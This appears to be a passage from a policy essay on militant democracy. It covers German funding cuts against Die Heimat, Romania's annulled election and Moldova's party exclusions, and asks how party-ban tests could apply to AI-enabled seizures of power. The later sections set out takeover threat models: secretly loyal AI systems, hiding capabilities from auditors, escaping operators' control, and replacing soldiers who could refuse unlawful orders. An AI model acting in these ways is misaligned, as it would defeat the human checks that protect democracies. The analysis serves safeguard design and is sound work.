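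The judges also pointed out that the party had received public money until 2020. They reasoned that no party wins enough votes to qualify without an organisation and serious efforts to realise its aims. That is true of every party that receives public money, so the requirement of planned action offers little protection to a hostile party with funding to lose. Meier made the same complaint about the Communist case.

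The party did not attend the hearing in July 2023, but the judges still examined whether the amendment respected the unamendable core of the constitution. They held that democracy guarantees equal opportunities only to parties that respect its basic principles, so parliament could treat the others worse.

When the judges excluded Die Heimat from state funding, the party at first lost only its tax benefits. A party qualifies for state funding only if it won at least 0.5 per cent of the vote at the last federal or European election, or 1 per cent at a state election, and Die Heimat had dropped below those thresholds in 2021. According to Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Ausschluss der Partei Die Heimat (vormals NPD) von der Parteienfinanzierung* (2024), the judges could still exclude it as a precaution, because the aim is to keep such a party away from public money for a fixed period.

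The procedure was disappointing as an early and mild measure. It took more than four years, longer than the attempt to ban the same party, and by the time the court ruled, the party had already lost its subsidies because it had won too few votes.

### A ban by another name

*Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* cites the jurists Jörn Ipsen and Thorsten Kingreen, who warn that a funding cut can amount to a ban in practice. Politicians might then use it in place of a ban, which would greatly reduce the protection that weak parties gained in 2017.

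The NPD's accounts suggest that this was a realistic worry at the time. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) puts the party's membership fees and donations at about €1.3 million in 2014, or 43.6 per cent of its income. Its total income was therefore about €3 million, and the state funding it received a year later would have been more than two-fifths of that. In December 2013 the party asked the court to order the payment of its subsidies, saying it could not otherwise afford lawyers for the ban proceedings. It had an interest in pleading poverty, but its accounts support the claim.

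The judges conceded part of the objection in 2024. They held that a funding cut affects equal participation in political competition about as seriously as a ban does, so they applied the same strict rules on informants as in ban proceedings. Given that comparison, it is awkward that they required no evidence that the party is dangerous.

Defenders of the amendment reply that it makes German law more proportionate, because the court can now reserve dissolution for serious threats. A party that loses its subsidies keeps its members, its assets and any seats it has won, and it can still campaign, collect donations and win elections. These differences are a good answer to the claim that the two measures are equivalent, even for a party as dependent on state funding as the NPD was.

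But the reply assumes that a funding cut spares the party something worse. Maurer and Spahr point out that the court could not have banned a party without potentiality anyway. For such a party, the cut is an additional restriction and turns it into a "second-class party" that competes under a state-imposed handicap. They still consider the amendment constitutional, partly because its conditions are strict enough to keep funding cuts a rare exception.

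A better defence is that a party's freedom to compete for votes does not include a right to be funded by the people it wants to disenfranchise. This argument does not depend on any forecast, so it makes sense to drop the potentiality requirement for funding and keep it for bans. Losing funding still handicaps the party, because its rivals continue to receive theirs.

### Using the funding cut against a large party

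The amendment's wording does not limit it to weak parties. On the day of the Die Heimat ruling, Bavaria's minister-president, Markus Söder, suggested using it against the AfD. Verfassungsblog's *Mehr als Lex NPD* (2025) also presents it as a middle course between carrying on as before and a ban. The AfD's voters would keep their deputies, whose removal would be the most troubling consequence of banning a party of that size.

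Ipsen and some other scholars assume that politicians have a duty to apply for a ban, which would prevent them from choosing a milder measure instead. Maurer and Spahr reject such a duty. In their view, the constitution obliges the institutions concerned only to consider an application seriously, and these institutions may decide that democracy is better protected without a ban.

The institutions can also apply for a ban and ask the court to cut the party's funding if the application fails. This is useful when it is unclear whether the party could achieve its aims. It would be much less useful against the AfD, where the main difficulty is proving what the party's aims are, because both requests require that proof.

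A funding cut would probably not stop a party with millions of voters either. Turkey's Constitutional Court cut the AKP's state funding in 2008, and the party went on governing. Small parties below the thresholds have no subsidies to lose, and large ones can look for donors. The cut is most likely to hurt a medium-sized party that depends on state money and has few wealthy donors. The NPD fitted that description well in 2015, but its successor no longer did by 2024.

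### Romania's annulled election

Graduated measures take time, because the state has to see whether a milder measure has worked before it tries a stricter one. Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist who ran for president of Romania without a party, had single-digit support in most polls shortly before the first round. He came first on 24 November 2024 with 23 per cent of the vote, which left the state two weeks before the run-off scheduled for 8 December.

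Romania's Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president, Klaus Iohannis, released intelligence documents describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, and influencers who had promoted Georgescu for money without saying so. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, the judges annulled the whole election. They cited undeclared funding and the covert use of digital technology and artificial intelligence, which in their view had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage.

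The judges based the annulment on the fairness of the campaign, so they did not have to decide whether Georgescu wanted to abolish democracy. This avoids the difficulty of proving hidden aims, but it requires someone to show that the manipulation could have changed the result, which is also difficult. The documents suggested that Georgescu had received a great deal of covert help. They did not show how many votes it had won him, though he would have missed the run-off with only about four percentage points fewer. Later in December, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a governing party, which denied that it had meant to help Georgescu.

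In an urgent report in January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, accepted that unlawful online campaigning and financing can justify annulling an election, but only in exceptional circumstances and if the violations may have affected the outcome. It added that a court must set out the violations and the evidence precisely, and must not rely on classified intelligence alone, because outsiders could not then check its reasoning. The Commission did not judge the Romanian facts, but the Romanian ruling, a few pages long and written within days, is hard to reconcile with that standard.

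In March 2025 the electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election, and the Constitutional Court upheld their decision. George Simion, another nationalist, ran with Georgescu's support and won the first round in May with 41 per cent, compared with about 37 per cent for the two men combined the previous November. Simion lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 46 per cent to 54. The annulment evidently did not reduce support for the nationalists, although it may have kept one of them out of the presidency.

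The usual tests for party bans would not have helped. In October 2024 Georgescu had no party, no seats and hardly any measurable following, so a court looking for specific and weighty indications of success would have found none. By late November his success was imminent in the ordinary sense. Much more modest measures, such as enforcing the rules on campaign spending and paid advertising during the campaign, had the best chance of helping.

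### Moldova's exclusions

Moldova began with the most severe measure, a party ban, and used lesser ones afterwards. Alecperov reports in *When democracy defends itself* that the country's Constitutional Court dissolved the pro-Russian Shor Party in June 2023, after the party had led months of protests against the government. In July parliament voted to bar the party's leaders from elections for five years. Successor parties appeared, and in September 2025 the electoral commission excluded two more parties from that month's parliamentary election, citing illegal financing and links to the Shor network.

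Alecperov defends these measures as a proportionate response to Russian interference. The threat was more than speculative, since Russia supports a separatist region on Moldovan territory. But illegal financing, which investigators can prove, is a better reason for excluding a party than its sympathy for Russia. A party excluded just before an election also has almost no time to challenge the evidence.

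### What can be undone

A funding cut is the easiest of these measures to correct if a forecast proves wrong. It ends after six years unless the applicants prove their case again, and because the party still exists, its conduct can show whether it has changed. A state could even repay the money, though that would not undo the effect of campaigns the party was unable to afford.

A ban has no end date. Refusing to register a party is almost as severe, but if the obstacle is the party's programme, the founders can change it. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Romania's refusal to register a communist party that would not dissociate itself from the former regime. The founders could in principle have dissociated the party from that regime and applied again.

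When a measure bars a candidate or annuls an election, its timing matters more than its severity. A court can restore a barred candidate to the ballot until shortly before the vote, but a ruling after someone else has won the office comes too late. An annulled election can be repeated, but not under the same conditions. When Romanians voted again after five months, the candidate who had come first was not on the ballot.

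## When power comes from AI capability instead of popular support

Călin Georgescu had no party and no seats, but he still needed more than a fifth of the Romanian vote. The other groups in the European cases also depended on people. Refah needed voters and deputies, ETA needed recruits, and the Nazis had both voters and storm troopers. The tests for party bans rest on the assumptions that nobody can take over a country without many willing helpers, and that a court can roughly judge how many there are from members, votes and seats.

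In the NPD case, the German judges examined the party's votes and membership. Some researchers think advanced AI could make a group dangerous even if it had almost no voters or members. No court has considered such a case or said what evidence could replace those figures, so applying the party tests to AI developers or governments is an extrapolation.

### Why taking power has required so many people

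A group's popularity was never a complete measure of the danger it posed to a democracy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile as a historical comparison for a sudden takeover. Salvador Allende's governing coalition won 44 per cent of the vote in March 1973, up from 36 per cent in 1970, but the army overthrew it six months later. Anyone who judged the threat to Chilean democracy by election results would have missed the danger from the army.

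But the Chilean officers still needed soldiers who would obey them. A coup depends on the cooperation of armed people, who are far fewer than the millions of voters needed to win an election. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI could undermine civilian control of the armed forces, draws on Singh's research on coups as a coordination problem within armies. Whether a unit joins a coup depends partly on whether its members expect others to join, so visible signs of control can matter a great deal.

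The need for helpers protects democracy in two ways. It makes plots easier to discover, because the organisers have to tell people at least part of what they want. The letters that exposed the Socialist Reich Party and the speeches that counted against Refah existed because both parties had to recruit and motivate followers. Helpers can also refuse, as when soldiers decline to fire or officials ignore an unlawful order. Courts deciding on party bans have relied heavily on the evidence left by recruitment, but they have had little reason to consider refusal.

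### The argument that AI could replace the helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They mean future systems that surpass people at most of the relevant work, and they describe three ways such systems could reduce the need for human support.

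A head of government or a military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. People who build AI systems could make them secretly loyal to someone other than their official users. A few people could gain exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and cyber operations.

Open loyalty to a leader is the simplest of these dangers, because nobody has to be deceived. Armies and ministries are supposed to carry out orders, and a government that automates them may see obedience as a virtue. The danger appears only when the leader gives an unlawful order and nobody is left to refuse it. Hidden loyalties require more assumptions, since the builders would have to mislead their colleagues, their customers and anyone who tested the system. The danger from exclusive access to the best systems depends on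 how far ahead those systems are and for how long.

Those who use AI to take or keep power could be outsiders or insiders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions foreign enemies, employees of the companies that build military AI, and politicians who want to stay in office. It also describes an economic route, in which a leading company or country uses a temporary advantage to secure chips, minerals or sites for power stations before others recognise their value. Much of this would be legal, as election campaigns are.

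*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI systems that companies use internally, gives the example of an executive who shares unrestricted access to the company's next model with a few trusted researchers. Without proper oversight, members of that group could use the model to increase their own power. The study adds that governments know little about what such systems can do or how companies use them, which makes it possible to act secretly and quickly.

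*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a gradual consolidation of power as probably more plausible than a coup. An elected government could automate one agency after another, each time for a reasonable purpose, until it no longer needed the consent of the people who used to work there. Nobody could say exactly when the threat had emerged, so a court would face the same difficulty that led the German judges not to require a concrete danger.

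But AI may also make a ruler depend on the company that supplies the systems, even as it strengthens the ruler's control over the population. The same paper cites Svolik, who explains that rulers fear soldiers and police because they need them to stay in power. With AI, a ruler may have to worry about engineers instead of generals. Far fewer people would be able to refuse to cooperate, though, and most of them would work for the same few employers.

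### The German factors, one by one

The potentiality test of 2017 lists several factors for judging whether a party could succeed. The table sets out what each factor shows about a party, whether it would still reveal a danger from AI, and what a court or regulator might look at instead. The substitutes and the judgments about them do not come from any court.

| Factor | What it shows about a party | Whether it still signals danger | Possible substitute |
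|---|---|---|---|
| Membership and its trend | How many people will work for the party | Very little, if AI systems do the work | Computing power, and the actor's share of the total |
| Organisation | Whether leaders can turn decisions into action | Yes, but a small team may be enough | Who can instruct the strongest systems, and who can overrule them |
| Mobilisation and campaigning | Whether supporters will turn out when called | Only if the plan needs public support | How much work AI agents can do without human approval |
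| Money | What the party can afford | Yes, probably more than before | Spending on chips, data centres and energy |
| Election results | How many voters support the party | Not for an actor that does not stand for election | How far public bodies depend on the actor's systems |
| Publications | How widely the party spreads its ideas | Partly, since the actor may not need to persuade anyone | Control over AI systems that many people use for information |
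| Alliances and supporting networks | Who would help the party | Yes | Contracts with the army, the police and ministries |
| Offices and seats | What the party can do by law | Yes, especially for a government | Command over AI in the security forces |
| Strategies and methods | Whether the party has a route around elections | Yes | Access to unreleased models, and the absence of outside audit |

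Computing power is the closest equivalent of party membership, because it can be counted and tracked over time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. The capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. One company's growth means little by itself, since its rivals are probably growing too. An actor's share of the total would be more informative, much as the German judges looked at the NPD's long decline rather than at one good year.

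Even a large share of AI chips shows only what an actor could do. The same chips can serve millions of ordinary customers or a handful of insiders, and the owner of a data centre may have no control over the models that run there. Chips are therefore much weaker evidence of what an organisation is likely to do than a party's membership is, because members have at least chosen to support the party's aims.

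Access to restricted models is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model, released in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version. This restriction has an obvious safety purpose, but it also means that a company decides who gets access, and someone worried about exclusive access could count that as a warning sign. A regulator would have to ask which organisations have been approved and whether anyone outside the company can check the list.

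AI in the security forces is probably the most telling substitute for popular support, because it would replace the people whose refusal to obey can stop a coup. The number of machines matters less than who can give them orders, whether they would carry out an unlawful one, and whether someone else can switch them off. Governments publish some information about what they buy for the army and police, but much of the relevant information would be secret.

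The absence of outside audit belongs on the list because a court cannot assess any of the other substitutes if nobody outside the organisation has examined them. It shows how little outsiders know about an organisation, not how powerful the organisation is. An unaudited company may be small and harmless, and an audit does not show that a powerful company is safe if the company chooses what the auditors see.

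### Success without votes

The German test already allows for success "by other means" than popular support, especially by force. A party with 0.1 per cent of the vote could meet the test if there were specific evidence that it was about to gain control of automated police units. That reading goes beyond any decided case, but it fits the wording of the judgment.

On force, however, the judges were concerned with parties that use violence, not with organisations that merely possess something they could use violently, since otherwise every arms manufacturer would qualify. The "atmosphere of fear" could be easier to apply. The judges required an objective effect on political freedom, and a local government would have one if it used AI surveillance so intrusively that critics stopped standing for office, even if nobody threatened them in person.

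The Federal Constitutional Court also counts the state's monopoly on force as part of the free democratic basic order. Only state bodies bound by law and subject to judicial oversight may use physical force. A police force whose AI systems obeyed one leader personally would violate this principle even if elections continued as before. The judges were writing about violent parties, but the principle is a better guide to the danger from automated forces than membership or vote counts.

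None of this gives the court power over an AI company. Article 21 applies only to parties. Article 9 has a separate rule for banning associations, but the constitution's framers did not design it for judging whether a company has become too capable. The court also cannot ban a government. If the threat came from the government and its majority in the Bundestag, the Bundesrat might be the only body willing to apply for a ban, and it could apply only against the governing party.

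### Proven aims without power, and power without proven aims

The German test permits a ban only when there are both hostile aims and some possibility of success. The NPD openly wanted to abolish the constitutional order but could not do it, so the test did not permit a ban. A leading AI developer or a government with automated forces might one day be able to do it, but there may be no evidence that it wants to, in which case the test would not permit a ban either. This was the right result for the NPD, but it is much less reassuring when an organisation could succeed whenever it chose to try.

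Dropping the requirement of hostile aims would be a poor solution. Every democracy has an army that could overthrow it, and several companies may soon have comparable AI systems. If capability alone justified dissolution, a state would have to dissolve its own army and all of those companies. Defenders of militant democracy could not justify this either, because their argument that the enemies of freedom have little claim to it does not apply to people who have shown no hostile intention.

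The chance that an actor destroys democracy is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose a small extremist party is certain to try but has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, while an AI developer has a 1 per cent chance of trying and a 30 per cent chance of success if it does. The developer is then three times as dangerous, at 0.3 per cent against 0.1 per cent. Both figures are far below the 2.5 per cent at which a ban became worthwhile in the error-cost model's original example, so the state should dissolve neither.

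A mild measure may still be worth taking against the developer. If an outside audit did a twentieth as much harm as a ban and stopped half of all successful attempts, the model would favour it at any probability above 0.05 / (0.5 × 50), or 0.2 per cent, and the developer is above that threshold. The numbers are invented, but they show why it makes sense to look for measures mild enough to impose on an innocent organisation, since at these odds 99 of every 100 such developers would be innocent.

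Courts have always looked for aims in speeches and internal documents, and these would still matter if they existed. A party has to announce at least some of its aims because it needs followers, and even a party that keeps them out of its programme has to tell its activists. Someone who could rely on AI instead of followers would not have to tell anyone, so AI could remove much of the evidence about aims along with the need for support.

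Conduct may be a better guide. In the German test, systematic preparation counts against a party even if each step is legal. A comparable test for AI could be based on acts that have little innocent explanation, such as designing a government system to obey one person rather than an office, hiding a model's abilities from auditors, or removing the staff who have to approve its actions. Refusing an audit would be more ambiguous, because companies and armies have secrets to protect. No court has developed such a test, and it would be hard to design one under which ordinary secrecy wouldn't count as evidence of a plot.

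A democracy could also consider whether anyone could stop the actor if its aims turned out to be hostile, instead of trying to judge those aims. Banks require two signatures for large payments whether or not they suspect the manager of theft. States have long protected themselves against coups by dividing armed power among separate forces, which *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* discusses as counterbalancing. The equivalent for AI would be to use several independent suppliers and give different people the power to shut systems down. Having five suppliers would offer little protection if one official could overrule them all. According to the paper, dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery.

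This approach treats everyone alike and doesn't require predicting who will turn against democracy. Unlike party bans, it also covers governments. But it shifts the problem to whoever designs and supervises the safeguards. A government that wanted to consolidate power would have a strong incentive to call its own control over AI companies a safeguard.

### Months instead of election periods

Parties usually take years to become dangerous. The Nazi party's rise between 1928 and 1932 took just over four years, which was exceptionally fast. The NPD's revival in eastern Germany was slower. The party was down to 3,240 members in 1996. In 2004 it won 9.2 per cent of the vote in Saxony and entered a state parliament for the first time in more than thirty years. Observers could follow such changes in election results and membership figures as they happened.

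AI capability can change much more than popular support between two elections. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart and colleagues report. This 48-point rise took less than one regular four-year Bundestag term. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, and between June and November 2026 alone it rose from 162 to 174.

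Some individual abilities appeared even faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about half a year after Opus 4.5, solved 88 per cent.

These figures measure how well models do on tests, and nobody knows what score would correspond to the ability to replace a police force. But they show how little warning an outsider might get. The Federal Constitutional Court took just over three years to decide the NPD case. At the recent rate, the index would rise by more than 40 points in that time, almost as much as it has risen since GPT-4, and newer systems would long since have replaced the ones the court was judging.

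Test scores may also arrive late, because outsiders can usually test a model only when its developer lets them. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their release, including for software migrations that the company says would otherwise have been infeasible. There is nothing wrong with testing a product before selling it, but it means that a company's staff can work with a model while the public, and perhaps the government, knows only about the previous one. A party that gains power by winning an election can't hide it in this way, because election results are public.

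Two things lengthen the warning time. Large data centres take time to build and are hard to hide, so computing power should give some notice of who might develop the strongest systems. Competitors also catch up. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scores 157 on Epoch's index, a level that OpenAI's best model had passed a little over four months earlier. With a lead that short, a company would have only a few months to exploit exclusive access before a rival had something similar. This gives some protection against a single dominant actor, but not against several dangerous ones. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

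A government can also act much faster against an AI company than against a party. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an unpublished directive on Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the directive barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models, and that it saw no way to comply except by switching both off for everyone. Fable 5 had been available for three days, Louie wrote in the newsletter *TAI #209*. The episode shows that a leading developer can still depend heavily on the state's consent. That is less reassuring to anyone who fears the state more than the company, because outsiders have little to examine when an order is unpublished.

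### Why AI may not replace cooperation soon

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known sceptics of rapid change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that AI is a separate, superintelligent species. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, explains that they distinguish the invention of a technology from its use in products and from its spread through society. A new language model is an invention, and a legal research tool that uses it is a product. The technology spreads only when law firms adopt the tool, a stage they thought was still distant for most generative AI.

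Applied to coups, this is a strong reason to doubt that a better model quickly brings political power. A model on a server cannot guard a ministry or arrest a judge. Someone has to build and test machines that can do these things, buy them in large numbers and connect them to a chain of command. Each step takes time and involves people who might object. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power and argue that people owe their power more to their tools than to raw intelligence.

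Tests of real work support them to some extent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by Epoch's standards for people. The two best models scored 65 per cent on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and none met the standard for an employee. If AI cannot yet replace the staff of a research institute, it is unlikely to replace the staff of a state, where mistakes are more dangerous and some colleagues may be resisting.

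But the gap is closing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete freelance projects from start to finish. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best system completed 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026. That rate is still low, and would be disastrous in an army, but the speed of the increase is a reason not to rely on it staying low for long.

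In a later note about a chart of Anthropic's internal automation, Narayanan argues that even fully automating individual tasks would not remove people from the process. Many software companies now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people to keep the work between tasks, which is hard to define. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control.

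If he is right, the people in between could also refuse to take part in a coup. How much protection they offer depends on how many of them remain and who chooses them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument does not require AI to replace everybody. A leader who once needed the cooperation of 100,000 soldiers and officials, and now needs only 500 handpicked ones, would find a coup far easier to organise, even if people still did essential work. Narayanan himself thinks the balance could break if AI systems improved themselves in a closed loop without human involvement.

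The argument from slow adoption is also weaker for governments than for the wider economy. AI will spread through law firms only as fast as thousands of partners decide to buy it, whereas a president or defence minister can order one organisation to adopt it. Armies are often slow to change too, but a leader who wanted to consolidate power would need to automate only a few critical units.

Lack of legitimacy is another obstacle. A group that controlled the security forces would still need people to pay taxes, keep the power stations running and accept its decisions. But many dictatorships have achieved this through fear and habit, so a lack of legitimacy is more likely to make such a regime poor and unstable than to prevent anyone from establishing it.

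In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among the harms that become more important if AI is a normal technology. They disagree with *AI-Enabled Coups* mainly about how suddenly AI could make one group dominant. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

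Much of the recent dispute concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that this is the right question for the safety debate and recalls Ramez Naam's argument that no such explosion is imminent. If Naam is right, a single company is less likely to gain an overwhelming lead. This weakens the argument about exclusive access much more than the argument about loyal AI in armies and ministries, because a government could automate those gradually with systems that its rivals also have.

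*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), by the philosopher Dan Williams, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The sceptics' evidence is mostly about speed. It is a good reason to doubt that an AI-based takeover is imminent, so nobody should restrict a particular company or government agency as if one were. But a parliament may need years to decide who can command automated police and soldiers and who can stop them. The possibility of such forces is reason enough to do that work, and it will be easier before a government depends on them.

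## Rules that tie action on AI to capability levels

Existing AI rules contain little that a parliament could copy to decide who may command automated police. Most of these rules, and most current proposals, concern catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help, or loss of control, in which a system escapes its operators' control. Of the rules in the table below, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, expressly covers systems that could overthrow a government. The European Union's AI Act covers serious risks to society in general, but it exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

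The rules are still worth comparing with the tests for party bans, because both reflect a choice between acting early on weak evidence and acting late. Some rules would trigger action against a type of system regardless of how anyone uses it. Others would trigger action only when serious harm is possible, when it is imminent, or after something has gone wrong.

| Rule | Trigger | Who measures it | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
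|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human-level ability across many tasks, the ability to disempower humanity, or listed "precursor" traits | A new federal agency | A ban on the system, and a pause in advanced AI development until the agency has rules | Bill, not law |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | More than 10^25 operations of training compute | The developer, who must notify the European Commission | Testing, risk reduction, security measures and incident reports | In force |
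| Developers' safety frameworks | A dangerous ability that the developer named in advance | Mainly the developer | Stronger safeguards or a delay | Company policy, which California requires large developers to publish |
| SAFE AI Act | Fast growth in capability, or a serious and immediate danger | A new regulator, with evaluators inside the companies | Limits on the pace of growth, or an emergency order to stop a model | Discussion draft |
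| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | A new regulator | No release without approval | Bill, not law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | The government may block the model | Confidential draft |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer | A report to the authorities within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |

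### Banning a type of system

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems in two ways. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

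Under the bill, as under the German aims-only test of 1956, nobody would have to show that harm is likely. But Sanders and Casar would ban a system for its power, even if its owner had no hostile aims, whereas the German judges banned the KPD for its aims although it had little power. Banning something for its power is easier to defend when it is a machine than when it is an organisation of citizens. A machine has no political rights to lose, and it might be dangerous whoever owned it, because someone could steal it or it could act against its owner.

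It is harder to say where the banned type begins. The bill also bans systems with listed "precursor" traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has those traits. Supporters can reply that a ban on precursors is meant to take effect before the dangerous system exists. That reply is fair if the trait leads to the danger, but many useful programs may share a trait with a dangerous one, and then the ban would mostly affect harmless products. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

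The reference to overthrowing the government covers fewer seizures of power than it seems to. It fits a rebel or a rogue system better than a president who uses AI to stay in office, because the president already leads the government. A leader might also need only ordinary machines that obey every order, and the second definition would not cover a machine that cannot plan a takeover itself.

### Acting when harm becomes possible

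The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those as capable as the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

In the 1950s the German court similarly presumed a danger from a party's aims, but the party could not rebut the presumption and was banned if the court ruled against it. An AI developer only has to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The error-cost model supports a low trigger for duties this mild. The Commission has been able to fine developers who breach them since August 2026.

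Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed compute threshold gradually becomes a worse guide to what a model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as saying that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

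The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to meet their duties, lists four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest of these to a threat to democracy. It would cover a model that could mislead millions of voters, but not one that ran a police force as its commander wished.

Developers use narrower triggers in their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, explains that developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or other weapons of mass destruction. To test for this ability, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and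 compare their success rates.

This is the closest AI governance comes to the "specific and weighty indications" that the German court demands, because it produces evidence about a particular model and a particular harm. But the companies disagree about which harms to track. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later.

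The burden of proof also differs from that in a party ban. In Germany the applicant has to show that the party could succeed. AI companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it could not do much harm, usually by pointing to tests it fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that this method is ceasing to work because the tests are no longer hard enough. When a model passes every test, its developer can no longer rule out that it is dangerous, though it may not be. If companies applied their frameworks strictly, they would have to hold back or heavily guard almost every new model. They have a strong commercial incentive to relax the frameworks instead, and they can do so as long as the frameworks are only company policy.

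### A limit on speed

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but only the SAFE AI draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

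Threats from AI come with less warning than threats from a political party. A limit that slowed development would give regulators more time to test each model before the next one arrived.

But a limit on speed is harder to apply than a threshold, because a regulator has to know how much more capable a new model is than some reference model, not just whether it is more capable. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can rank models but cannot measure the distance between them, because a small increase in score may reflect a huge gain in real ability or almost none. If that is right, an annual limit of, say, ten points on some index could allow a dangerous gain one year and forbid a trivial one the next.

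Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. At the recent rate, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by about 21 points in that time. The draft is not close to becoming law either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Waiting for an imminent danger or an incident

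The SAFE AI Act would also allow the government to stop a model in an emergency. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says this power would be limited to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Anthropic has proposed a more exact version. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), its draft bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The bill would require evaluators who found such a risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

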